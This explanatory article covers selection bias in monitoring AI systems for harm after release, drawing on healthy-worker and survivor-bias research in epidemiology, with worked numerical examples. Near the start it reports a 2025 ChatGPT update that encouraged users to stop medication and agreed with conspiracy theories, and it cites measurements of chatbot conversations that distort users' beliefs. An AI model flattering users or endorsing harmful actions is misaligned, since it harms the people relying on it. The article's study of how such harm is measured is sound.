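# Selection bias in monitoring AI systems for harm after release

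## How a harm rate is estimated and how selection distorts it

Post-deployment monitoring tracks what happens to people once an AI system is in public use. Tests before release cannot replace it, because developers do not foresee every use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted conversations in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. The company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this fault was easy to catch because it was widespread and led to popular posts, and that subtler faults may be harder to catch. Monitoring is still patchy even where regulators expect it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard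 for AI-Based Digital Health* in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

A monitoring team usually wants to estimate the harm rate, which is the share of the system's users who came to harm, but it can observe only some of those users. Selection bias is the error that occurs when the chance of being observed depends on things related to the harm. Epidemiologists have studied it for decades, notably in factories, where workers who fall ill tend to leave and so drop out of the data (the healthy worker effect).

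### Who is visible in each source

Evidence about a released system comes from four places, and each one shows a different group of people.

A usage log is a provider's record of interactions with its system, and it includes only people who are still using the product. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 and found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in 0.076% of them. Privacy restrictions limited the team to single transcripts, so they could not see what happened to users afterwards.

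User feedback comes only from people who choose to rate a response, and few do. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, 372 users produced about 36,000 turns of conversation over nine weeks and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. People also don't reliably complain about what may harm them. Sharma's team found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

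Incident reports describe people whose harm somebody else thought worth recording. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

Surveys and experiments cover people who accept researchers' invitations to take part, and these people can differ from the general population. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited about 9 million people and recruited about 5% of them; 11% of its participants smoked, compared with 19% of the general population (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017, *Collider scope*).

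### Harm, denominator and estimand

A harm is a specified bad outcome for a person, such as a suicide attempt, a financial loss or the onset of dependence. Logs contain text but seldom show whether a harm occurred, so analysts tend to count a stand-in, such as messages that suggest suicidal intent. Exposure is contact with the suspected cause, here how much and for how long someone used the system. The denominator is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could have occurred.

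Changing the denominator can change the rate a great deal. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same signs appeared in 0.03% of messages, a rate one-fifth as high.

For many AI systems, nobody outside the provider has the denominator of a harm rate, which is a measure of how much the system is used. Self-driving cars are an exception. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) could divide incidents by distance because California's motor vehicle department holds records of autonomous miles driven. Without such a figure, a rising count of incidents may reflect a more dangerous system, wider use or more news coverage.

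The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for writing one down: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subjects at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. Filling in the template shows differences that a percentage alone hides. OpenAI's 0.15%, for example, is a share of the people active in a given week. Suppose a fixed group of users were active every week for a year. The yearly share would also be 0.15% if the same people showed the signs each week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if different people did each time. The weekly figure is consistent with both cases, and it leaves out anyone who had already quit.

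Monitoring also tends to conflate how common a harm is among users with how much of it the system caused. The second is a different estimand, the difference between the risk users face with the system and the risk the same people would have faced without it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have had those thoughts anyway, since, as the company observes, emotional distress exists in every society. The figure helps estimate how many people need a careful response, but not how many the chatbot made worse.

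Experiments can address the causal question. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and be willing to abstain for $40 a week. The result is therefore about established daily users in the United States who were willing to stop for that payment. The study excluded people who had tried ChatGPT and quit within days, as well as those too attached to give it up for the amount offered. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* treats the effect in a general population and the effect in a selected sample as separate estimands, and selection can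 bias an estimate of either.

Censoring can also distort a harm rate. It happens when observation of a person ends before anyone knows whether the harm will occur. If someone closes their account in the third week and has a breakdown in the fourth month, the log will not include the breakdown. The remaining users can stand in for those who left only if people leave for reasons unrelated to the harm. Otherwise, the censoring is called informative. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives the example of a study of HIV patients in which the sickest are the most likely to miss appointments, so those who still attend look healthier than the group that enrolled.

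### The selection identity

The size of the error follows from the definition of conditional probability. The share of all users who are both harmed and observed can be written in two ways:

P(harm) × P(observed | harm) = P(observed) × P(harm | observed)

The vertical bar means "given". Dividing both sides by P(observed) gives the identity on which the rest of the subject depends:

P(harm | observed) = P(harm) × P(observed | harm) / P(observed)

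The left-hand side is the rate a monitoring team calculates from its data, while P(harm) is the rate the team wants to estimate. The two are equal only when harmed people are as likely to be observed as people in general.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 users, or 200 people, come to harm. If many of them quit, the team might be able to observe only 30% of the harmed users but 80% of the unharmed. It would then see 60 harmed users and 7,840 unharmed ones, and estimate a harm rate of 60 out of 7,900, or 0.76%, which is well under half the true rate. If the harm instead keeps people using the product, the two percentages might be reversed. The team would then see 160 harmed users and 2,940 unharmed ones, and estimate a rate of 5.2%, although the true rate is still 2%.

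Writing the identity in odds (the number harmed divided by the number unharmed) makes it simpler:

observed odds of harm = true odds of harm × P(observed | harm) / P(observed | no harm)

The distortion depends only on the last ratio, which can be called the visibility ratio, and not on the overall share of people observed. In the first example the ratio is 30/80, or 0.375, and for a rare harm the observed rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by that number. If 3% of the harmed and 8% of the unharmed were visible, the estimate would still be 0.76%, from a tenth of the data. An estimate can therefore be unbiased when the response rate is low, and biased even when the log is huge.

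*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared surveys of COVID vaccination in India with official vaccination records. A survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 37% on average, while a survey of about 2,700, designed as a proper sample, was off by 14%. The larger survey also had narrower confidence intervals, so its estimates looked more certain even though they were less accurate.

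Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are safer than levels, because a constant bias cancels out when years are compared. This works only if the visibility ratio also stays constant. If a product change led distressed users to leave sooner, the ratio would fall and lower the observed rate of distress, even if nobody were better off.

The visibility ratio cannot be calculated from the observed people alone, because it depends on how many harmed people are missing from the log.

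### Selection on a common effect

Selection can distort estimates of how common a harm is, and it can also create a false link between a harm and its supposed cause. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that "selection bias" has traditionally meant an unrepresentative sample in descriptive work, but has a narrower meaning in causal work, where it refers to this kind of false link.

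A causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, can show the mechanism. In a diagram with the variables "distress", "heavy use" and "observed", one arrow runs from distress to observed, because distressed people are more likely to quit. Another runs from heavy use to observed, because heavy users are more likely to stay. No arrow joins distress and heavy use. "Observed" is called a collider because two arrows meet there. An analyst who looks only at observed people has fixed the collider's value, which makes distress and heavy use appear related.

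Munafò and colleagues illustrate this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. The tosses are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees one tail knows that the other coin shows heads.

For the chatbot case, take 500 heavy users and 500 light users, with 20% of each group in distress. Among light users, 60% of the undistressed and 20% of the distressed stay. Among heavy users, 90% of the undistressed stay. The apparent link between use and distress then depends on how many distressed heavy users remain:

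| Distressed heavy users who stay | Distress among observed heavy users | Distress among observed light users |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.3% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.7% |

In the top row heavy use looks dangerous, and in the bottom row it looks protective. It is neither. The middle row shows no link because distress cuts the chance of staying to a third in both groups. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, state the general rule: two causes of selection stay unassociated in the sample when their effects multiply exactly, and become positively or negatively associated when the joint effect is larger or smaller than that. So knowing that distress and heavy use both affect who stays is not enough to predict the direction of the error. One has to know how they combine. (All three rows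 also understate distress, which was 20% throughout.)

Selection bias can arise even when harm itself does not make people stop using an app. Hernán and colleagues define selection bias as conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of it and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. A month of sleeplessness would be enough if it made someone more likely both to abandon the app and to become depressed later.

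### Selection, confounding and measurement error

Two other errors can produce the same wrong number, and they call for different repairs.

Confounding occurs when exposure and harm share a cause. Lonely people, for example, may use a companion chatbot more than others do and may also be more likely to become depressed. Heavy users would then have a higher rate of depression even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone and researchers followed every user to the end of the study. Random assignment removes this problem because chance, rather than loneliness, determines who uses the chatbot.

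Selection bias can arise even in a randomized trial, because people drop out after they are assigned to groups. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 76% of the fourteen-day group (233 of 306) answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial ended, compared with 66% of the one-day group (209 of 319). The follow-up result would be wrong if, for example, lonely people were more inclined to skip the survey in one group than in the other, but unequal dropout alone does not prove that it is wrong. The problem is more severe in usage logs. Sharma and colleagues describe a user who acts on Claude's advice, regrets it and never returns to the conversation to say so. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and they regard their estimates as a likely lower bound because the logs miss such cases.

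Measurement error occurs when the analyst wrongly classifies people who are in the data. Providers use automated classifiers to find worrying conversations, but when a harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag 0.23% of users, and more than four in ten of those flagged will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and compares it to screening for a rare disease. Classifiers also miss real cases. The first-stage filter in the Claude study discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Researchers can estimate both kinds of error by having people label a sample of transcripts, as Sharma's team did, but labelling can't recover data on users who stopped using the system.

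### Three gates

A harmed person has up to three gates to pass before appearing in an estimate: remaining a user, being sampled, and being reported. Each has its own visibility ratio, calculated among those who passed the gate before, and the ratios multiply:

overall ratio = ratio for remaining × ratio for sampling × ratio for reporting

Different gates apply to different sources. The first two apply to usage logs. The third also applies to feedback, since the user has to click to give it. An incident database can avoid the first gate, because a family may report the death of someone who had stopped using the product months before. A survey of the general public can also reach former users, if they answer.

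Because the ratios multiply, errors at different gates can offset one another, and fixing only one gate may make the estimate worse. For example, harmed users might be half as likely as others to remain, but twice as likely to be sampled if they do, because they have more conversations. The overall ratio is then 1, and the estimate is correct by luck. If the team changes its sampling to give every remaining user an equal chance, the ratio drops to 0.5 and the estimate falls to about half the true rate.

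The gates also differ in how well they can be measured. A provider sets its own sampling rule, so it can calculate the sampling ratio directly. The reporting ratio can be measured where there is an independent count of cases. In California, for example, companies testing self-driving cars must file collision reports, which researchers can compare with press coverage. For the first gate, the provider knows who left and when, but it cannot learn from its own logs what happened to them next.

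## The healthy worker effect in occupational studies

Workers tend to have lower rates of death and disease than the general population, even when their job does some harm. This is called the healthy worker effect, and the departure of sick workers is only one part of it. Epidemiologists who study the effect have usually been able to find out what happened to the people who left, unlike analysts of usage logs.

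### Origins

Like most writers, Shah (2009), in *Healthy worker effect phenomenon*, credits the observation of the healthy worker effect to William Ogle, a physician at the General Register Office in London. In a letter to the Registrar-General in February 1885, Ogle compared death rates in about a hundred occupations, using the 1881 census and the deaths of 1880 to 1882. He scaled the rates so that the rate for all men aged 25 to 65 was 1,000. On this scale, the rate was 891 for coal miners, 973 for blacksmiths, 1,051 for tailors, 2,020 for general labourers in London and 2,182 for men with no occupation.

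Ogle warned against reading these figures as a ranking of how healthy the trades were. A weak young man would become a tailor rather than a blacksmith, so the heavy trades started with stronger men. A miner whose health failed had to find lighter work or stop working. Many such men became messengers, street sellers or general labourers, and their deaths counted against those occupations instead of mining. Ogle saw no remedy for this. He advised readers to ignore small differences between trades but thought the large ones were real.

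The effect got its name almost ninety years later, in a 1974 study of rubber workers by Anthony McMichael and two colleagues. In 1976 McMichael examined how the effect distorts the standardized mortality ratio, the usual summary of deaths in a workforce.

### The standardized mortality ratio

The standardized mortality ratio (SMR) compares the deaths in a group with the deaths that would have occurred if the group had died at the rates of a standard population, usually the whole country:

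SMR = observed deaths / expected deaths

To find the expected number of deaths, an analyst multiplies the years of observation that workers contribute at each age (person-years) by the national death rate for that age, then sums the results. Analysts usually match the rates by sex and calendar period too. Suppose a factory's workers contribute 10,000 person-years in their forties and 5,000 in their fifties, and the national death rates at those ages are 3 and 8 per 1,000. The expected number is 30 + 40 = 70. If 56 workers died, the SMR is 56/70, or 0.80.

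The factory's workers were fit enough to get the job, so their low death rate does not show that the factory protects them. Without the exposure, perhaps only 49 of them would have died, instead of 56. The job would then have killed seven people, even though the standardized mortality ratio (SMR) shows 20% fewer deaths than expected. McMichael argued that the general population includes people too ill to work, so comparing workers with it makes a job look safer than it is.

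Mortality among workers is typically about 20% lower than expected from general population rates. In *The healthy worker effect in US chemical industry workers*, Burns, Bodner and colleagues found a standardized mortality ratio (SMR) of 0.79 among 114,683 employees. In *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)*, Costello, Chen and colleagues (2020) counted 20,565 deaths among 38,549 General Motors workers in Michigan and calculated an SMR of 0.91, which implies about 22,600 expected deaths.

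McMichael also cautioned that a single SMR averages over groups in which the effect differs, for example by age, cause of death and time since the start of observation. Among the General Motors workers, the SMR was 0.75 for heart disease but 0.96 for cancer. Li and Sung (1999), in *A review of the healthy worker effect in occupational epidemiology*, suggest that cancer shows a smaller deficit because employers can screen out only illness that already affects a person's ability to work, and most cancers do not disable people for long before they die. By contrast, a man who dies of chronic lung disease may have been too ill to get a job for the last ten years of his life.

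### Selection at hiring and selection afterwards

The healthy hire effect is the bias that arises because people who get jobs are healthier than the general population researchers compare them with. The healthy worker survivor effect arises after hiring, because less healthy workers leave sooner and so accumulate less exposure.

Fox and Collier (1976), in *Low mortality rates in industrial cohort studies due to selection for work*, measured the effect of selection at hiring separately from the survivor effect, in which healthier workers stay in the industry longer. They studied all the men in Great Britain who had ever been exposed to vinyl chloride monomer, a chemical used to make PVC plastic. Within five years of entering the industry, the men's standardized mortality ratio (SMR) was as low as 37% of the expected figure, and for circulatory and respiratory disease it was as low as 21%.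 The SMR then rose with time since entry, and the deficit had almost disappeared after 15 years. To isolate the survivor effect, Fox and Collier compared men who were still alive 15 years after entry by whether they still worked in the industry. Those who had left had an SMR about 50% higher than those who had stayed. The gap was widest among men aged 25 to 44, and for lung cancer and respiratory disease.

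The rise over time fits the idea that a medical check at hiring does little to predict a person's health decades later. Li and Sung report two other possible explanations. Exposure accumulates with time, so some of the rise may be due to harm from the job. The SMR also weights each group's death rates by that group's own age structure, so SMRs from different periods are not strictly comparable.

The mortality deficit does not always fade. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, followed 93,918 South Korean medical radiation workers and found SMRs of 0.44 in men and 0.53 in women. The ratios were highest in the first ten years of follow-up, the reverse of the British pattern. Doctors and nurses may have better medical care and healthier habits than the public throughout their careers, which would keep their advantage from fading.

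Left truncation means that a study misses people who left before observation began. It can happen whenever a cohort includes people hired before follow-up started. Suppose a factory hires 1,000 people in 1960, and the 100 who are most sensitive to a solvent quit within five years. Researchers who enrol everyone on the payroll in 1970 will miss those 100, and may conclude that people tolerate the solvent well.

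Costello and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving out workers hired before 1938. However, they started following each worker only after three years in the job, which they acknowledge causes some left truncation, since people who last three years may differ from those who quit sooner. The one-month account rule in the chatbot trial by Zhao and colleagues has the same effect.

### Comparing workers with other workers

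Researchers usually address the healthy hire effect through internal comparison, comparing heavily exposed workers with lightly exposed or unexposed workers from the same workforce. Everyone in the comparison was healthy enough to get hired, so most of the hire effect cancels out. Some of it can remain if the employer requires greater fitness for jobs with heavier exposure.

Shah gives an example from a 1965 study of British gas workers by Richard Doll and colleagues. Heavily exposed men had an SMR of 1.05, which suggests a small excess of deaths compared with the country as a whole. But unexposed men in the same industry had an SMR of only 0.84. Dividing 1.05 by 0.84 gives 1.25, so the heavily exposed men's death rate was roughly 25% higher than that of their unexposed colleagues. This figure is approximate, for the reason Li and Sung give about comparing SMRs. Internal comparison can't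 show how workers fare relative to the public, and it fails when everyone in the workforce has the same exposure.

The survivor effect also remains. Researchers often measure exposure cumulatively, as the concentration of a substance multiplied by the years spent working with it. Workers who stay longer therefore have more exposure, and they tend to be healthier.

Suppose a harmless job employs 1,000 people, of whom 200 are frail and 800 robust. Over the study period 20% of the frail and 5% of the robust will die, whatever they do. Half of the frail and a tenth of the robust leave early:

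| | Frail | Robust | Deaths | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left early (low exposure) | 100 | 80 | 24 | 13.3% |
| Stayed (high exposure) | 100 | 720 | 56 | 6.8% |

People with high exposure die at about half the rate of people with low exposure, so the job looks protective. If the job did cause some deaths, this pattern could hide them. The error comes from the link between health and the amount of exposure. Better follow-up alone would not remove it, because the table already includes everyone and the researchers have recorded every death.

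### The three conditions for survivor bias

Garcia, Picciotto and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the healthy worker survivor effect in cancer studies*, list three conditions that together produce the problem:

1. Leaving work predicts later exposure.
2. Leaving work is associated with the disease.
3. Past exposure makes leaving work more likely.

When all three hold, employment status is both a confounder and a step on the causal path from exposure to disease. In a hypothetical study of whether a factory chemical causes cancer, men who had left by 1980 had no exposure at the factory that year and were in worse health than the men still there. Employment status in 1980 therefore confounds the link between exposure in 1980 and cancer, and the analyst should adjust for it by comparing men of the same employment status.

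If exposure to the chemical in 1970 made some men ill during the 1970s and they left work because of it, their employment status in 1980 is partly a result of that exposure. Adjusting for employment status then removes part of the effect that the analyst is trying to measure.

Adjusting for employment status can also create a false link between exposure and illness. Employment status is a collider because past exposure and poor health both lead workers to leave. Among those who left, workers with little exposure are more likely to have left because of poor health, so low exposure will be associated with illness even if the chemical is harmless.

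An analyst using ordinary regression thus gets a biased answer either way. Garcia and colleagues distinguish the survivor effect, which is the pattern in the data, from survivor bias, which occurs only when someone analyses that pattern with an unsuitable method. James Robins originally developed the g-methods to avoid this bias.

### The test among autoworkers

Garcia and colleagues checked the conditions in 31,485 workers from three General Motors plants in Michigan, part of the larger cohort that Costello's team studied. The suspected hazard was metalworking fluid, which cools and lubricates metal during cutting and grinding. It comes in three types: straight (oil-based), soluble (oil mixed with water) and synthetic (without oil). The team estimated each person's exposure from job records and air samples, and used the state cancer registry to find 1,739 people whose first cancer was diagnosed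 between 1985 and 1994.

The team took the first condition as true by definition, since people who leave a plant are no longer exposed there. They noted that some may have gone to other car plants that used the same fluids, but they could not check this.

The study calculated hazard ratios for the link between leaving work and disease. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another, so 1 means no difference. After adjustment for past exposure and other factors, leaving work did not predict cancer overall or prostate cancer. The ratio was slightly raised for colorectal cancer and somewhat raised for lung cancer, where it was of borderline statistical significance.

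These weak results could be due to ordinary retirement, which has little to do with health, so the team looked separately at people who had left work by age 50. The hazard ratio in this group was higher for every cancer outcome they examined. They thought it more likely that poor health had led to both the early departure and the cancer than that leaving work had caused cancer.

The third condition also had support. Exposure was associated with leaving for each type of fluid among men, and for soluble and synthetic fluids among women. Counting only exposure from at least 15 years earlier did not change this conclusion.

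The pattern among men was uneven, however. For straight and soluble fluids, men in the second quarter of cumulative exposure left sooner than the least exposed, whereas for synthetic fluid only the most exposed did. If exposure drives people out, the most exposed should leave fastest, but workers reach the highest cumulative totals by staying a long time, so the survivor effect may itself have weakened this link. Garcia and colleagues concluded that future studies of these cancers should use g-methods.

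The conditions do not hold everywhere. *Component Associations of the Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in Medical Radiation Workers* reports the same kind of test in South Korea. In its mortality analysis, the hazard ratio for the link between past radiation exposure and leaving work was 1.06 among men but 0.82 among women, so more exposed women were less likely to leave. Employment status was clearly associated with mortality in both sexes (hazard ratios of 1.90 and 1.74) but only weakly with cancer incidence. The same workforce can therefore have a strong survivor effect for one outcome and little for another.

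The bias can be large. When Lee and colleagues replaced a conventional regression with a g-method, the estimated hazard ratio for radiation exposure and death rose from 1.26 to 2.55 among men. Among women it fell from 2.12 to 0.72, but the confidence interval (0.40 to 3.69) is too wide to show whether radiation was harmful.

### Better jobs, cleaner posts and deaths in service

The survivor effect occurs when workers in poor health are more likely to leave, but some workers leave for better jobs and may be healthier than those who stay. Suppose that 20 of every 100 leavers go because of illness and have a 30% risk of disease, while the other 80 go to better jobs and have a 5% risk. The average risk among leavers is 10%. If stayers also have a 10% risk, leaving will not predict disease, even though a fifth of the leavers left because of illness. The two groups bias the estimate in opposite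 directions, and a change in the job market could stop the biases from cancelling out.

Knowing why people left would help, but Garcia and colleagues could not distinguish layoffs from resignations, so they treated every departure as voluntary.

Lu and Liao (2026), in *Unstable hours, unequal health*, had better data because the US Current Population Survey asks people whether they have cut back or stopped work for health reasons. They counted these work limitations as a harm instead of dropping those people from the analysis. Among women, unstable hours had no clear association with changes in self-rated health, but the predicted chance of a health-related work limitation was 5.2% with highly volatile hours and 2.5% with stable ones. A study restricted to women still working normally would have missed this difference.

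Another problem arises when workers move to a cleaner post in the same company, possibly because of ill health. They stay employed, but their exposure falls. The same three conditions can apply, with a change of post in place of leaving work. The cleaner post also receives people who are already ill, as general labouring did in Ogle's figures, and this raises the disease rate in the comparison group.

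*Occupational exposures and kidney cancer*, a study of 25,000 men in the offshore petroleum industry, describes how the healthy worker effect can arise. Since 1990, offshore workers have had to renew a medical certificate every two years, and they can lose it because of conditions such as obesity or high blood pressure, which are known or suspected risk factors for kidney cancer. The resulting job changes can lower exposure among the men at highest risk, and may even reverse the apparent effect of an exposure.

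Such moves do not always follow ill health. *Healthy worker survivor analysis in an occupational cohort study* compared 31 Dutch agricultural workers who had moved to lower exposure over five years with 113 whose exposure had stayed the same and 35 whose exposure had risen. The groups did not differ significantly in respiratory health or allergies at the start. With only 31 people in the first group, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

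A death in service should count as a death among current workers, because the worker's exposure continued until death. If an analyst instead treats the last day on the payroll as a departure, leaving will appear to predict death simply because death ended the employment.

How often this happens depends on the disease. Someone who dies of a sudden heart attack has no time to resign first, whereas a slow lung disease may force someone out of work years before they die. Cancer lies in between. Of the 1,517 men with cancer in Garcia's study, 394 (26%) were still employed at diagnosis. The survivor effect should therefore be stronger for harms that develop slowly and interfere with work, which fits the wide gap Fox and Collier found for respiratory disease.

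### Following people after they leave

Researchers can study the survivor effect in this detail because they can usually trace people who have left. Costello and colleagues kept following workers after they left General Motors, finding deaths through the US Social Security Administration, the National Death Index, death certificates and state files. They report losing fewer than 0.5% of workers over 74 years. That figure probably understates the losses, since they counted someone as lost only on reaching 106, the oldest age at death in the cohort, without a recorded death. A worker who had died abroad at 70 could have remained in the data as alive for another 36 years.

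This is easier in countries with national identity numbers. Lee and colleagues used them to link South Korean workers to death records and the national cancer registry. In *The Healthy Worker Effect in Cancer Incidence Studies* (2013), Kirkeleit, Riise and colleagues linked 366,114 Norwegian workers to a registry that had recorded 11,271 new cancers among them. Registries also have gaps. Michigan's began in 1985 and covers only diagnoses made in the state, so it missed cancers that autoworkers developed earlier or after moving away.

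Studies that follow only current employees lose this advantage. Wen and Tsai (1982), in *Anatomy of the health worker effect*, suggested that "active worker effect" might be a more accurate name, and Li and Sung urge researchers to trace pensioners and others who have left. In the harmless job example, 80 of the 1,000 workers die, or 8%. Researchers who saw only the stayers would count 56 deaths among 820 people and report 6.8%. Without data on the leavers, they also could not discover that the stayers were healthier.

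A usage log doesn't show what happens to people after they stop using an AI system, just as a study of current workers misses those who have left. Linking former users to a death or cancer register would require reliable personal identifiers, which many accounts lack. Many of the harms people attribute to chatbots, such as dependence or distorted beliefs, would not appear in either register.

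## Users who leave after being harmed

If a product harms some of its users and they quit, the people still using it will tend to be the ones it harms least. A company that measures harm among active users may then find less of it each month, even if the product stays the same. Epidemiologists use the term "depletion of susceptibles" for a fall in the observed rate of harm that occurs as the people most easily harmed leave the group. The problem is familiar in drug research. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes how patients who react badly to a medicine may stop taking it before a study begins.

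### The argument and its weak points

The argument that data on active users understate harm has four steps:

1. Harm makes some users leave.
2. The provider does not observe what happens to people after they leave.
3. The users who stay are less susceptible to the harm.
4. The rate of harm among active users is therefore lower than the rate among everyone who started.

Some people say they quit because of harm. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analysed 318 posts by teenagers about Character.AI, a platform for talking with chatbots that play characters. In 40 posts (12.6%), the writers had come to see their own use as unhealthy. But in 18 posts they linked lower use to new friends, a partner or other priorities, and in 17 they blamed content filters that had made the site dull. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026)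 reports a similar mix of motives among 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. One thought the relationship unhealthy, another no longer needed the distraction, and others ran out of things to talk about. These people chose to post or be interviewed, so their accounts show that the motives exist but not how common they are.

Departures because of a price rise, boredom or a better rival do not change the visibility ratio if they are equally common among harmed and unharmed users. Teenagers who leave because they have made friends are a bigger problem for the argument. They are probably doing well when they leave, so their departure raises the rate of harm among those who stay. Similarly, workers who leave for better jobs can offset the effect of those who leave because of illness.

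A bad experience may not drive people away. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), students who received inconsistent answers kept using the system for longer, and one persisted through 141 turns of errors. Longer use gives errors more chances to appear, which could explain part of this link. A faulty line of code is also a much milder problem than a mental breakdown.

Sometimes the provider removes the users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) compiled cases in which companies withdrew or changed AI companions, and found that the most common reason was safety or regulatory compliance, with 15 cases, including restrictions on minors by Character.AI and Meta. If minors are more vulnerable than adults, banning them immediately lowers the logged harm rate. Part of that drop may be real protection, but the provider cannot tell how much from the log.

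Providers can sometimes observe users who leave. Seven of the 16 young adults had broken up with their AI companion, and five of the seven later went back, so a provider's log may record the same person again. The log may also contain harm that occurred before someone left. Users who move to another system are harder to account for. Six of the Reddit posts described trying similar sites. Someone who becomes dependent on one chatbot may switch to a competitor's, whose log then shows a new user who is already dependent. The first provider will then underestimate the harm its chatbot causes, and the competitor will overestimate the harm caused by its own.

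The argument depends most on the remaining users being less susceptible to harm. Suppose every user had the same 1.9% chance of harm each month and everyone who was harmed quit at once. The monthly rate among the remaining users would stay at 1.9%, because those who left had been at no greater risk than those who stayed. The rate falls only if some users are persistently more at risk than others.

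Such differences matter more for some harms than for others. *Point*, a commentary on whether epidemiologists should follow people from their first exposure, discusses studies that included women already taking hormone replacement therapy. These studies were badly wrong about heart attacks, because the hazard ratio reversed over time, but they roughly agreed with randomized trials on blood clots, strokes, and breast and colon cancer.

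People also stay for reasons unrelated to how well they resist harm. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political discussion on Reddit, found that users' posting volume strongly predicted whether they stayed, but their level of polarisation did not. If heavy use of a chatbot raises the risk of harm, and heavy users are more likely to stay, the observed rate of harm would rise. Harms that increase use, such as dependence, would also raise it.

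### A cohort of 10,000 users

Suppose 10,000 people start using a product in the same month. Of these, 1,000 are susceptible to harm, and each month 10% of them are harmed and 30% leave. Of the other 9,000, 1% are harmed and 5% leave each month. The table shows how many people are active at the start of each month and how many are harmed during it.

| Month | Susceptible users | Other users | Harmed that month | Monthly rate |
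|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 190 | 1.90% |
| 2 | 700 | 8,550 | 156 | 1.68% |
| 3 | 490 | 8,123 | 130 | 1.51% |
| 6 | 168 | 6,964 | 86 | 1.21% |
| 9 | 58 | 5,971 | 65 | 1.09% |
| 12 | 20 | 5,119 | 53 | 1.03% |

The monthly rate falls by almost half although neither the product nor anyone's risk has changed. Susceptible people make up 10% of users at the start and 0.4% by month twelve. More than half of the fall happens by month four, so a study that begins later misses most of it.

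The example requires only that susceptible people leave faster, whether or not the harm itself is their reason.

Whether data on active users understate harm also depends on the quantity being estimated. Of the original 10,000 users, about 10.6% are harmed at least once during the year while still using the product. Among those active in month twelve, the share who have ever been harmed is slightly higher, at 11.6%, because they have had twelve months of exposure, while many of those who left had only one or two. If everyone had kept using the product all year, 17.4% would have been harmed. Data on the remaining users therefore understate the risk of a full year's use, but not the share of original users who were harmed while using the product.

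### Mistaking depletion for a safer product

Suppose the company releases a safety update at the start of month seven, and the update has no effect. In the cohort above, the average monthly rate still falls from 1.52% over the first six months to 1.09% over the next six, so the company could announce that the update had reduced harm by 29%.

Most companies track all their active users rather than a single cohort, so susceptible people keep joining the group they measure. If 10,000 people with the same mix joined every month, the overall rate would settle at about 1.16%, still far below the 1.9% that newcomers face. A successful advertising campaign would raise the rate, and a slump in sign-ups would lower it towards 1%, so a product that was losing popularity could appear to be getting safer.

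Changes in who is using a product have misled people about other trends. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that trends in how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot reflected differences between users who started at different times, rather than changes in individual users' behavior. In the Reddit study of Brexit, too, an apparent shift in opinion came from who stayed on the platform, not from people changing their minds. Changes in a group's membership can also make something look worse than it is. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* explains that a vaccine can seem to lose its effect as the most susceptible people catch the disease and are no longer counted among those at risk.

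*Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies* points out that depletion can also distort randomized trials. The same could happen when a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product.

Suppose version A behaves as in the table. Version B causes a fifth less harm to both kinds of user (8% and 0.8% a month), and 5% of each kind leave. Version B's monthly rate stays at 1.52%, while version A's falls below that in month three. By month twelve, version A appears about a third safer, although it harms both kinds of user more often. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* examined this mechanism in simulated trials, where the hazard ratio changed from year to year as one group lost its susceptible people faster than the other.

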